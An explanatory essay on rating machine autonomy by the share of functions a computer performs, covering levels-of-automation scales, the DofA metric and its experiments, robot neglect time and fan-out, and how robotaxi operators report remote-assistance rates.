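# Rating machine autonomy by the share of functions a computer performs

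## What it means to give a machine a share of a function

Many cars can do part of the work of parallel parking. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes a semi-automatic version in which the car controls speed and steering and the driver keeps some control of the brakes. The fraction of the job that the car does is its machine share. More generally, a machine share is the percentage of a function, a stage of work or a whole task that a machine performs. A function is any piece of work that the system has to get done, such as steering or watching for a gap. Researchers have rated a simulated industrial plant, mobile robots, an electricity grid, a spacecraft planner and software agents in this way, often to determine which of two systems is more autonomous.

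Someone must decide which of a system's functions go to people and which go to machines before anyone can calculate the computer's share. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with equipment, call this division function allocation. Much of their writing on it contains no percentages.

### Lists, levels and stages

The usual starting point is a report on American air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). Fitts and his colleagues were planning research for a future control system and had to consider which functions should go to human operators and which to machines. They sketched four possible systems, ordered from least to most human involvement but with no quantities attached. The first was fully automatic. In the second, people monitored automatic equipment and took over in an emergency.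 In the third, semi-automatic machinery did most of the work and people performed certain critical functions. In the fourth, people kept primary control, with better displays and computers to help them.

To help choose, the report compared the abilities of people and machines in what are known as Fitts's lists. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. The machines of 1951 were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. The report warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build.

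Someone who applies the lists literally assigns each function entirely to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reports critics' objection that this amounts to looking for points at which a machine can replace a person. Most machine shares rest on the same idea of substitution, since a piece of work that moves from the human to the machine is counted as the same size.

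The nearest Fitts and colleagues came to counting the columns was in a passage about dividing work among people, where they suggested finding out how many tasks one person performs and how important each one is. Their example was a pilot making an instrument approach, who has a great deal to do at once. A radar operator on the ground can watch the aircraft's position and give him headings and rates of descent, or a computer on board can tell him what changes of bank and pitch to make. Either way the pilot has less to work out, but the computing passes to a machine only in the second case. A machine's share of functions therefore describes a whole system and may be a poor guide to the load on any one person in it.

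The best-known scale came out of a different setting. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, and defined ten levels of automation. A level of automation is a rank on an ordered scale that runs from fully human to fully machine. Cummings gives the scale in a later wording, which in outline runs:

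| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
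| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The numbers on the scale are only ranks. The scale does not define the distance between one level and the next, so level 8 is not twice level 4. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees. The person's silence counts as a no at level 5 and as a yes at level 6. From level 7 to level 9 the computer always carries out the action, and only what the person hears about it afterwards varies. Moving a system from level 7 to level 9 therefore raises its rank by two without giving the computer a larger share of the action. Cummings reads the scale as mainly one of authority, concerned with who makes the final decision, and that reading fits the middle levels well.

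Even the level assigned to a given design depends on which version of the scale is used. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, attribute to Sheridan and Verplank a version in which a computer that offers options and suggests one is at level 3. In the table above, suggesting one option is level 4.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and a system can rate high in one stage and low in another. Its four ratings make up its stage profile. Hornbæk and colleagues give moving a radar sensor mechanically to lock on to a target as an example of low-level automation in acquiring information, and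 projecting the trend of a plant's output from past sensor data as an example of low-level automation in analysing it. Their example for the decision stage is a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. If the system recommends a course that the pilot can ignore, it may be at level 4. If it takes control when the pilot fails to act, it could be anywhere from level 5 to level 8, depending on how much time the pilot has and when the system informs him.

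The model ranks automation "from fully manual to fully automatic" but has no unit for measuring it as a percentage, so a display cannot be rated as doing 40 percent of the analysing. The four ranks also do not combine into a single overall rank, so comparing two profiles requires a further rule. In *Designing automation for human use* (2000), Parasuraman himself called the model qualitative and distinguished it from the quantitative models that various researchers had proposed.

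### Where the percentages come from

The percentages have other authors, who counted something: tasks, minutes, or the actions in a log. The habit is not confined to human-factors research. I-Connect007, a trade outlet for the electronics industry, sorts mechanization in the making of circuit boards into six classes by the percentage of the work that machines do. The nearest thing to an official definition is Electropedia's *degree of automation* (2013), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical technology. There the term means the proportion of automatic functions among all the functions of a system or plant. (Reviewers of experiments use the same phrase for an ordering of systems, with no proportion in it.)

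Every such figure has the same general form:

machine share = machine part ÷ total

If a machine does 6 of a system's 8 tasks, its share is 6 ÷ 8, or 75 percent. The part and the total (the denominator) have to be in the same unit. People have measured shares in time, distance, logged actions, information, output, tasks, and tasks weighted by importance.

Electropedia's version requires that the system have stated limits, so that it is clear which functions belong in the total, and that the functions have weights. A note adds that operation is fully automatic if the system automates every function except switching on and off. A person may therefore still press the start button on a fully automatic machine, but an analyst who counts pressing it as a function will calculate a share below 100 percent.

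The formula also requires work that can be divided into a human part and a machine part. Hornbæk and colleagues distinguish several ways of sharing control, and not all of them allow this. Semi-automatic parking is a case of partitioning, in which person and machine handle separate parts of a task. An automatic gearbox relieves the driver of changing gear, which is also easy to count because the machine takes over the whole job. Power steering is harder to count because it extends the driver's effort, so driver and motor turn the same wheels at the same time. An analyst who counts tasks might credit all the steering to the driver, while one who measures turning force might credit most of it to the motor.

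### One car, two shares

Suppose, with invented figures, that parking a car takes two minutes and consists of four tasks. Car A has parking assistance.

| Task | Seconds | Who does it in car A |
|---|---|---|
| Drive along the street looking for a space | 90 | Driver |
| Measure the gap | 5 | Car |
| Steer and drive into the gap | 20 | Car |
| Straighten up and stop | 5 | Car |

The car does 3 of the 4 tasks, so the machine share is 75 percent when counted by tasks. Those tasks take 30 of the 120 seconds, so the share is 25 percent when counted by time. Both figures are correct. They differ because the driver's single task takes the other 90 seconds.

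The machine's share depends as much on where the system's limits are drawn as on the unit of counting. If parking begins only when the driver has found a space, the first row of the table no longer applies and the car does everything that remains, so its share is 100 percent whichever unit is used.

A more awkward difficulty is that the assistance itself creates tasks. While the car steers, the driver has to watch it and be ready to brake for a pedestrian. Nobody had to do this supervision before the car could park itself. Parasuraman and colleagues note more generally that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can impose new coordination demands. If supervision goes into the table as a fifth task, car A's share by tasks falls from 75 to 60 percent. Its share by time falls to zero if the analyst credits the car only with time in which no person is involved, because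 the driver is now busy for all 120 seconds.

### From share to autonomy

People infer from these figures that a system with a larger machine share than another is more autonomous. This inference conflates automation, autonomy and agency, which mean different things. Automation, on the definition that Hornbæk and colleagues quote, means that a device or system carries out all or part of a function that a person used to carry out or conceivably could. Autonomy, in the models that compute shares, means operating without human involvement. Agency is the capacity to act for goals or reasons of one's own, and accounts differ on what this requires.

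At the top of the range, automation is very nearly what these models mean by autonomy. Under Electropedia's definition of *automatic operation* (2013), all the functions of the control equipment run without action by a human operator. This similarity is probably why the step from a machine's share of functions to its autonomy seems so short. But the definition covers only the control equipment, so a thermostat can meet it while a person chooses the temperature. The step to agency is longer, although ordinary usage in the field makes it look short too. Hornbæk and colleagues call technology that can do things on its own an agent, and say that its users interact with something that "may have agency".

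Even leaving agency aside, a second car shows a problem with the inference. Car B drives itself along the street until it finds a space, then hands over to the driver, who measures the gap, steers in and straightens up. If the four tasks and their times are the same as before, car B does 1 of the 4 tasks and drives for 90 of the 120 seconds. Counting tasks gives car A 75 percent and car B 25 percent, but counting time reverses the scores, so which car rates as more autonomous depends on the measure.

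For some pairs of cars, the choice of unit makes no difference. If car C does everything car A does and also finds the space, C's share is at least as large as A's by tasks, by time, or with any non-negative weights, provided the total stays the same. The inference is strongest in such cases, but simply comparing what the two cars do would give the same ranking without percentages.

To compare A and B, somebody has to choose a denominator and justify it. A designer who wants to free the driver's attention has a reason to count minutes, while one who wants to know which skills the driver still needs has a reason to count tasks. Neither is by itself a reason to think one car is more autonomous than the other.

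## A simulated plant rated by weighted tasks

When tasks differ in size, an analyst can give each one a weight and use the total weight as the denominator. Electropedia's definition uses weighted functions. Fifteen years before it, Wei, Macwan and Wieringa (1998) proposed three kinds of weight in *A Quantitative Measure for Degree of Automation*. Their measure, DofA, is the total weight of the automated tasks divided by the total weight of all tasks. Braun, Flad and Hohmann, in *A Continuous and Quantitative Metric for the Levels of Automation*, later compared fourteen ways of defining levels of automation, and DofA was the only quantitative one.

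### The formula and its weights

Lecture slides from TU Delft, the Dutch university where Wei and Wieringa worked, contain the formula. Written out for *n* tasks, it is:

DofA = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each *w* is the weight of a task. Each *a* is 1 if the machine does that task and 0 if a person does it, with nothing in between. A fully manual system therefore scores 0 and a fully automatic one scores 1. If all the weights are equal, DofA is a plain count of tasks. Doubling every weight leaves the score unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. (The version of the equation in Haass, Warrender and colleagues (2015), in *Toward an objective measure of automation for the electric grid*, subtracts the fraction from one while still setting *a* to 1 for the machine. Taken literally, it gives the human share.)

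An analyst can weight a task by its effect on system performance, its demand load or its mental load. Demand load is the work a task imposes, whoever does it. TU Delft's *Cyber Ergonomics Mental Load* slides define it as the time a task requires divided by the time available, so a task that takes 20 seconds and must be finished within 40 has a demand load of 0.5. Haass and colleagues describe it as mainly the physical demand on the person. The two definitions could give quite different weights to a task such as watching a gauge.

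Mental load is how hard the operator finds the task. The Delft slides treat it as subjective and dependent on the operator's physical and psychological state. Two operators could therefore give the same plant different scores on this weighting, even though the machines do the same work.

An invented plant with four tasks shows how much the weights can matter.

| Task | Weight by effect on performance | Weight by mental load |
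|---|---|---|
| Hold the temperature | 5 | 1 |
| Hold the pressure | 3 | 1 |
| Sort the alarms | 1 | 3 |
| Plan the next batch | 1 | 5 |

Suppose the owner automates two of the four tasks. The machine share by count is 50 percent, whichever two they are. If the tasks are weighted by their effect on performance, automating temperature and pressure gives 8 ÷ 10, or 80 percent, while automating the alarms and the planning gives 2 ÷ 10, or 20 percent. Weighting by mental load reverses the two figures. A DofA figure is therefore close to useless without the name of its weighting.

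Braun and colleagues point out that rating each task as either 0 or 1 also limits the measure to cases where an analyst can define discrete tasks, which rules out shared control like power steering. Their example is an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot as the car nears an obstacle. The driver can still speed up by pressing harder, so neither 0 nor 1 describes who controls the speed.

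Braun and colleagues' own measure is how far the automation narrows the options open to the person. It is 0 if the options are the same as under manual control and 1 if the automation leaves none. They tried it on three simulated driver aids in a car approaching a stationary one from 150 metres away. System A, whose pedal began to push back at 100 metres, averaged 0.56 over the approach. System B pushed twice as hard and averaged 0.57, and system C pushed as hard as B but started at 130 metres and averaged 0.64. This measure removes the need for task weights, but the analyst has to choose a penalty for each possible driver action instead. They used the size of the driver's input as an example.

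### Taking the automation away

When automation fails, some of the *a*'s change from 1 to 0, which lowers the DofA score. Wei and Wieringa (1998), in *Transition behavior of mental load and performance when automation level changes*, presented an experiment on such drops at a conference in Kassel in December 1997. They expected the operator's mental load to jump when the automation failed, then settle at the level it would have had if the plant had run at the lower DofA from the start. They also expected performance to fall and recover in the same way.

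The simulated plant had 12 coupled subsystems, or cells. A change in one cell affected those further along. Each cell was first-order, meaning that its output moved smoothly towards a new value when its input changed. An automatic cell had a proportional-integral controller, a common industrial type that corrects for both present and accumulated error. For a manual cell, the operator had to supply the input, bring the output to a requested value and keep the other cells where they were.

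Wei and Wieringa weighted the cells by demand load, so the score depended on both the number and the location of the automatic cells. TU Delft's slides therefore plot DofA separately for cells 1 to 6 and cells 7 to 12. All the automatic cells used the same type of controller, so two versions of the plant with the same number of controllers could have different scores because the controllers were at different points in the chain. The higher score would mean that the operator had less to do, not that any controller was more capable or more independent.

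Six male students from the faculty took part after an hour and a half of training. They received a fixed fee and a bonus for good performance. Each completed six sessions of 18 minutes. The division of tasks stayed the same throughout session 1, at a DofA of 0.85, and session 2, at 0.17. In the other four sessions, some of the automatic cells switched to manual control after nine minutes. The students rated their mental load at minutes 6, 12 and 18 on the Rating Scale Mental Effort, which runs from 0 to 150. Performance was scored as ten minus the system's error, so higher scores were better.

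The largest absolute drop came in session 3, from 0.85 to 0.17. Average load was 29.67 before the drop, 98.0 just after it and 78.33 later on. Performance went from 8.90 to 7.06 and then back up to 7.76. The four sessions with a failure compare as follows:

| Session | DofA before and after | Load before | Load just after (calculated) | Load later | Performance before, just after, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
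| 3 | 0.85, 0.17 | 29.7 | 98.0 | 78.3 | 8.9, 7.1, 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.67, 0.16 | 69.5 | 108.2 | 91.3 | 8.8, 7.3, 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.53, 0 | 71.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 8.9, 4.5, 6.2 |
| 6 | 0.70, 0.28 | 48.5 | 103.8 | 83.3 | 8.9, 7.8, 7.5 |

The load figures for the minutes just after the failure are estimates, because the students rated the whole interval from minute 6 to minute 12, and the failure came in the middle of it. Wei and Wieringa assumed that the three minutes before the failure felt like the first six minutes of the session, and that a rating is an even average over time. For session 3, their formula gives 2 × 63.83 − 29.67, or about 98.0, which implies that the rating at minute 12 was 63.83.

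The assumption of an even average may be wrong. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, discusses evidence that people may rate a period by its critical moments rather than by its total load. If the students did this, the formula exaggerates the peak. In all four sessions the rating at minute 12 works out lower than the rating at minute 18, so the peak appears only after the calculation. The data support the claim that load rose when the automation failed, but they give much weaker support to the claim that it then fell. Wei and Wieringa themselves called for real-time measurements, such as physiological ones.

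The recovery in performance is also uncertain. Performance fell significantly after the failures, but the improvement afterwards was not statistically significant in sessions 3, 4 and 5, and the average slipped slightly in session 6. Wei and Wieringa regarded their recovery hypothesis as proved because the later scores did not differ significantly from their predictions for the lower DofA. With six people, a real difference could easily be statistically insignificant. In session 5, which ended with the students having to control all 12 cells, the predicted load was 88.1 and the average rating was 98.8.

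The failures were also mild. The experimenters told the students in advance when the automation would fail and which cells they would have to take over, so nobody had to notice or diagnose a fault, and little depended on the outcome. An unexpected failure would probably be harder on the operator. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes evidence that operators can be slower or less accurate when taking back control than when doing the task without automated support, and a review of 18 experiments found the same kind of decline in performance at higher degrees of automation. The sessions also ran in the same order for everyone, which mixes the effects of practice with those of DofA.

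Wei and Wieringa recommended that operators have support from diagnostic tools or other people in the minutes after a failure. They also wanted operators to take over tasks on a schedule, to keep in practice. Both recommendations seem sensible even if the exact size of the peak is wrong.

### Two curves through five points

The measure would be more useful if an engineer could predict load and performance from it before building anything. The 1998 paper had found that mental load fell in a straight line as DofA rose, and that performance followed a second-order polynomial, a curve with a single bend. Wei and Wieringa fitted the same two forms to data from the first part of their sessions, before any automation had failed:

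Load = 88.11 − 48.99 × DofA (R² = 0.57)

Performance = 6.67 + 6.4 × DofA − 4.51 × DofA² (R² = 0.99)

R² is the share of the variation in the points that the fitted line or curve accounts for. The fitted performance curve peaks at 8.94 when DofA is about 0.71, where its slope, 6.4 − 9.02 × DofA, equals zero. It then falls to 8.56 at full automation. A designer could take this to mean that automating about 70 percent of the weighted work is best and that automating more lowers performance.

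Five points cannot support that advice. Here are the averages next to the values that the two equations give:

| DofA | Load, measured | Load, fitted | Performance, measured | Performance, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 73.0 | 79.9 | 7.60 | 7.62 |
| 0.53 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 8.89 | 8.80 |
| 0.67 | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.84 | 8.93 |
| 0.70 | 48.5 | 53.8 | 8.90 | 8.94 |
| 0.85 | 35.5 | 46.7 | 8.90 | 8.86 |

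Measured performance was best at a DofA of 0.85, not near the fitted peak, although it beat the score at 0.70 by only about a thousandth of a point. The four averages from 0.53 upwards lie within 0.06 of one another, while the six students' scores at each level had standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.20. The bend in the curve depends almost entirely on the one low score at 0.17. A curve that rises and then flattens would fit these data about as well as one that turns down, and no session tested a DofA above 0.85.

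The high R² is limited evidence of a good fit, because a second-order polynomial has three coefficients and five points leave only two degrees of freedom. The position of the peak also depends on which session supplies the last point. Sessions 1 and 3 both began at 0.85. The load fit uses the rating from session 1, but the performance fit uses the score from session 3 (8.90). Using the session 1 score (8.77) moves the peak from 0.71 to between 0.66 and 0.67.

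The average load rating fell by only 3.5 points between a DofA of 0.17 and 0.67, then by 21 points between 0.67 and 0.70. Two versions of the plant with almost the same DofA therefore felt very different to the people running them. Some of that difference may be noise, since there were only six students and the standard deviations were 16 and 24. It may also mean that adding up the loads of separate tasks misses what happens when one person does them together. A standard test of the fitted line's slope, using only these five averages, gives a p-value of about 0.14, so it can't rule out a flat line at the usual 0.05 level. The earlier experiment is stronger evidence than this one that load falls as DofA rises.

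The choice of weights can also make the reasoning circular. If an analyst weights the tasks by mental load, DofA is by definition the share of mental load that automation removes, so a finding that load falls as DofA rises is partly built in. Wei and Wieringa weighted by demand load, which makes the prediction more of a test because demand load comes from the task, while mental load comes from the person. Even then, an automatic task adds nothing to the human side of the formula, although somebody still has to watch it. The fitted line gives a load of 39 at a DofA of 1, which is an extrapolation but agrees with the common experience that monitoring takes effort.

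### When the machine does most of one task

Hancock's experiment is relevant to the rule that a task is either automatic or manual. He had 12 pilots (eleven men and one woman, averaging 1,183 flying hours) do three tasks at once in a flight simulator. They kept the aircraft on a path (tracking), corrected warning lights and gauges that went out of range (monitoring), and dealt with targets on the ground by identifying the target, selecting the right weapon and releasing it (targeting).

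Only targeting was automated, and under full automation the computer did all of it. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Each pilot flew five trials, alternating between fully manual and automated and starting with manual. The three manual trials lasted four minutes each, and the two automated trials, one at each level, lasted six. Hancock varied which level came first. He also made the computer choose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial. After the fully automated trial, he asked the pilots how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, so that they could not ignore it.

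Hancock did not calculate a DofA, but he describes targeting as nominally a third of the demand on the pilot, which would put full automation at 33 percent. Whether partial automation gets a different score from both full automation and fully manual flying depends on how finely the analyst divides the tasks. An analyst who treats targeting as a single task has to enter either 0 or 1 for it, so partial automation gets the same score as one of the other two. If the analyst splits targeting into its three steps and weights them equally, the computer does two of them under partial automation, for a score of about 22 percent.

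According to Hancock, the pilots tracked best under full automation, next best under partial automation and worst under manual control. (The average tracking errors in his text, 1.19 for manual and 1.37 for automated trials, contradict this, but he reports that automation helped in his statement of the result, his abstract and his graph's caption.) When monitoring, however, pilots responded faster under partial automation (3.28 seconds) than under full automation (3.81 seconds). Neither time differed significantly from that in the manual trials.

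By this measure, raising DofA from 22 to 33 percent improved one of the remaining tasks and slowed the other. Hancock suggests that under full automation the computer could fire while the pilot was looking elsewhere, so pilots kept their eyes near the centre of the display, away from the lights and gauges at the upper left. Under partial automation no weapon could fire without the pilot's consent, so pilots were freer to look around. He did not record eye movements, so this remains an interpretation.

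Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control over the release of weapons. The evidence is narrower than that.

The differences between partial and full automation in tracking and monitoring only just reach statistical significance with 12 pilots. He could not compare targeting because the pilots did none of it under full automation. He acknowledges that how much monitoring speed is worth giving up for better tracking depends on the flight.

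The pilots' workload ratings did not differ between conditions, which fits poorly with a simple rule that load falls as the machine's share rises. But this result does not refute the Delft line. The automated trials were two minutes longer than the manual ones, and Hancock suggests that the extra time may have hidden a difference. The pilots were also skilled enough to cope easily with all three conditions, whereas the Delft students were controlling an unfamiliar plant after brief training.

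### What the weights cost

Using DofA outside a laboratory requires finding the weights first. TU Delft's slides list system analysis, simulation and task analysis as ways to obtain demand load, and performance, physiological or subjective measures for mental load. Finding the weights is manageable in a simulation with 12 similar cells, since the experimenters wrote the equations and could switch any cell to manual control. In a working plant, somebody would have to do a task by hand to rate its mental load, even if it had been automatic for years.

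Drawing up the list of tasks takes a lot of work, and the list can go out of date when the equipment or procedures change. Haass and colleagues wanted a measure for electricity control rooms. They judged that suitable weights were difficult or slow to determine by experiment, so they chose to count actions in the control-room logs instead. In their survey of work citing DofA, they found a few values calculated for simulated systems and none for a system in service.

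## Robots and vehicles rated by time or distance without human control

Rating a mobile robot by time or distance does not require assigning weights to its functions. An analyst records when a person takes control and when they give it back, then divides the time or distance without human control by the total. Roboticists have rated machines by time for more than twenty years, and politicians and journalists now use similar figures when they argue about driverless taxis. The same machine can score very differently depending on what the analyst counts as a person taking control.

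### Two percentages that add up to 100

*Classifying Human-Robot Interaction* (Yanco and Drury, 2004) lists headings for describing any system of people and robots, such as the number of people per robot and how much harm a failure could do. One heading, autonomy, is the percentage of time that the robot carries out its task on its own. Another, intervention, is the percentage of time that a human operator must control it. The two always add up to 100. Yanco and Drury call their definition of autonomy very simple and refer readers who want a fuller set of classes to other work.

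They rated several robots as examples:

| Robot | What it did | Autonomy | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robonaut | Copied the movements of an operator wearing special gloves and glasses | 0% | 100% |
| Wheelesley | Carried a user who chose the direction, while the wheelchair kept to the middle of the path and avoided obstacles | 75% | 25% |
| Polly and Minerva | Gave tours of a laboratory floor at MIT and of the Smithsonian museum | Near 100% | Near 0% |
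| Carmel and Dervish | Found their way around indoors and made deliveries | Near 100% | Near 0% |

Yanco and Drury had already published the same definition and ratings in 2002, in *A Taxonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*. They wanted finer distinctions than an earlier classification that had only two classes, "without autonomy" and "with some autonomy". They mentioned in a footnote that Robonaut's researchers were looking into giving it some autonomy, but its rating was still 0 in 2004.

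These ratings measure how much the robots needed an operator, which is a poor guide to how sophisticated they were. The ratings at the two ends are plausible, since Robonaut did nothing unless its operator moved and nobody steered Minerva round the museum. But Robonaut was a NASA humanoid with working hands, built for use in space, while Polly, which scored nearly 100, could find its way around one floor of a building using a map.

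The definition also leaves out some human work. Yanco and Drury list five roles a person can have with a robot: supervisor, operator, teammate, mechanic or programmer, and bystander. Only time spent controlling the robot counts as intervention. An hour in which a supervisor watches the robot without touching the controls therefore counts as autonomous, even if a programmer spent a month beforehand preparing its map. Yanco and Drury classify the number of people separately, so a robot that needs three operators at once for a tenth of the time gets the same 90 percent as one that needs a single operator for that long.

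Some robots can do more or less of the work as circumstances change. For example, an operator might override one of the robot's decisions, or the robot might take over when it loses contact with the operator. Yanco and Drury give such robots a range instead of a single figure. The range describes what the design allows, so someone would still have to time the robot to find its share of the work on a particular day.

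### A wheelchair with two drivers

Wheelesley's 75 percent is harder to explain because the user and the wheelchair steered at the same time but at different levels. If the user chose to go left, the chair turned left while keeping clear of the wall. Neither controlled any stretch of the journey alone, so their roles can't be divided by time.

An analyst could get almost any figure, depending on what they timed. The user was responsible for the direction throughout the journey, which suggests 100 percent intervention, but the chair was also checking for obstacles throughout, which suggests 100 percent autonomy. The two figures are supposed to add up to 100. The analyst could instead time only the moments when the user gave a command. If a ten-minute trip needs 20 commands of one second each, intervention is 20 seconds out of 600, or about 3 percent, and the chair scores 97. The same chair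 scores 83 in a crowded building where the trip needs 100 commands.

Yanco and Drury do not show how they arrived at the figure of 75. It is probably a judgement of how much of the driving the wheelchair did, which Yanco was well placed to make because she wrote her doctoral thesis on it. If so, the figure is a share of something like effort or the number of decisions, and is not comparable with one based on measured time.

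A division by function suits the wheelchair better. Redfield (2021), in *A review of robotics taxonomies in terms of form and structure*, charts a scheme by Beer and colleagues that assigns sensing, planning and acting to the human, the robot or both. These functions are close to the four stages of Parasuraman's model, with analysing and deciding merged into planning. At the level called assisted teleoperation, which includes automatic obstacle avoidance, the person does the planning, and both person and robot sense and act. Wheelesley seems to fit this level. The description includes no percentage, but a designer can see from it what the user has to be able to do.

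Redfield's chart also lists Yanco and Drury's measure, but as the percentage of time without human *support*, while the original definition refers to *control*. The change makes no difference for Robonaut, but it can determine whether a person's time counts at all when a car asks that person for advice and then drives itself.

### How long a robot can be left alone

Yanco and Drury mention that autonomy can also be measured by how much a person can neglect the system. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure this as neglect time, which is the average time a robot goes on working acceptably after an operator gives it an instruction and turns to something else. The analyst times this over many trials.

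"Acceptably" means above a performance threshold that the analyst must choose. Performance tends to fall the longer the operator is away, and it falls faster in complicated surroundings, so a robot has no single neglect time. A delivery robot might work acceptably for an hour in an empty corridor but only two minutes in a busy one. This property is more broadly called neglect tolerance. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used it to determine how much free time a robot leaves its operator and whether the operator could manage other robots in that time.

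Neglect time converts into a share once the analyst also knows how long each interaction takes. If a robot runs for a time *N* on its own and then needs a person for a time *I*, the two shares are:

intervention = I ÷ (N + I)

autonomy = N ÷ (N + I)

Olsen and Goodrich call the person's share robot attention demand. Its inverse, (N + I) ÷ I, is the fan-out, or the number of such robots that one person could run by going from one to the next. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, worked with an equation of this kind, which relates fan-out to the time a robot stays active and the time each interaction takes. Three invented robots show how the quantities fit together:

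| Robot | Runs alone for | Then needs a person for | Autonomy | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 90% | 10 |
| Q | 90 minutes | 10 minutes | 90% | 10 |
| R | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 75% | 4 |

P and Q have the same autonomy by Yanco and Drury's measure, but Q can work alone long enough for its operator to take a lunch break. P and R can work alone for equally long, and R scores lower only because helping it takes longer. If a designer gives P a better control panel and the minute of help shrinks to 30 seconds, P's autonomy rises from 90 to about 95 percent, although the robot has gained no new abilities. A share of time therefore partly measures the interface. Neglect time avoids this particular problem.

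The same arithmetic gives another reason to doubt that Wheelesley's 75 percent is a share of time. If the user intervened 25 percent of the time, the fan-out would be 4, meaning one person could run four wheelchairs. But Wheelesley's user rode in the wheelchair and had to direct it for the whole trip.

When researchers measure neglect time by watching operators at work, they record how long the operator chose to leave the robot alone. A nervous operator comes back early, which makes the robot look less capable than it is. The fan-out formula also assumes that no two robots need help at once. When they do, one has to wait, so a person can usually manage fewer robots than the formula predicts.

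*Autonomy*, an online reference text on human-robot interaction, accepts neglect tolerance as a working measure for mobile robots but notes that it leaves out the kinds of intelligence Turing had in mind, which may matter more for a conversational robot. It also suggests that working with people as a peer may be harder for a robot than full autonomy. A good robot colleague has to be able to work alone when appropriate and also handle social interaction. Such a robot might spend more time with people than a simpler one, which would lower its neglect tolerance score.

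### One robotaxi fleet in minutes and in miles

These measures suit robotaxis because staff in remote centres help the cars when they get stuck. The *New York Times* reported that workers at Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, intervened to help its cars every 2.5 to five miles. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the website Hacker News with a rare public figure, saying that the cars had remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, on average, in complex urban environments.

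According to Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), Vogt said the newspaper's figure was how often a car started a session with remote staff, and that many sessions ended before a person had looked at them. Gizmodo took his reply as largely confirming the story and concluded that the cars did not always drive themselves.

Vogt's percentage and the distance between sessions are compatible, although the percentage suggests a nearly independent fleet and the distance suggests a dependent one. If the cars averaged 10 miles an hour in city traffic, including stops, they would take 27 minutes to travel 4.5 miles, and 2 to 4 percent of that time is 32 to 65 seconds. Both figures would then be right if a session lasted between about half a minute and a minute.

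Counting rides gives another answer again. If a typical ride is three miles and the sessions come at regular intervals of 4.5 miles, two rides in three include a session. If they come at random with the same average, about half do. So the fleet could truthfully have had any of these descriptions:

| What is counted | Result for Cruise |
|---|---|
| Time without a remote session | 96 to 98% |
| Distance between sessions | 4 to 5 miles |
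| Sessions per 100 miles | 20 to 25 |
| Three-mile rides without a session (assumed ride length) | About 33 to 51% |

A manager deciding how many remote staff to hire needs to know how much time remote sessions take. A passenger who dislikes sitting in a stationary car would learn more from the share of rides that include a session. An engineer comparing this year's software with last year's might prefer the number of sessions per mile, as long as the cars still drive on similar streets.

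A fleet's average miles between sessions can mislead because it includes miles driven without passengers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. If a fleet averages ten miles between sessions, half its miles are empty, and every session happens with a passenger on board, passengers travel only five miles between sessions. An operator could raise its average without improving its software by sending empty cars around quiet streets.

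Cruise's 2 to 4 percent may also not count as intervention in Yanco and Drury's sense. A session that ended before anyone looked at it involved no human control, and in many of the others a person may have only given advice while the car drove itself. If "controlling" is read strictly, intervention was less than 2 to 4 percent and could have been close to zero.

### What the operators disclosed in 2026

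On 3 February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run or test self-driving vehicles. He asked how often their vehicles called on remote staff, per mile or per trip, and in what share of cases the human input changed the vehicle's plan. His office's report on their answers, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that all seven had refused to say how often their vehicles sought remote help. It accused them of hiding their vehicles' "true level of autonomy".

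The companies gave different reasons. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered only that the frequency varies. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial secrets. Tesla did not address the question in its letter, but said that some of the answers would reveal trade secrets. May Mobility also claimed confidentiality, but added that no standard exists for these figures, so they "aren't comparable and could be misleading". Waymo argued that the raw number of requests was not material to its system's performance, because the car resolves the vast majority before a person answers. It said that requests per mile had fallen, but did not give the earlier or current rate.

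The Cruise figures support May Mobility and Waymo's concern. A company whose cars request help early as a precaution would look worse than one whose cars request it only when they are stuck, even if people did the same amount of work for both. But this is a reason to publish more numbers, with definitions. Markey had asked for the proportion of sessions that changed the vehicle's plan, which would have largely answered Waymo's objection.

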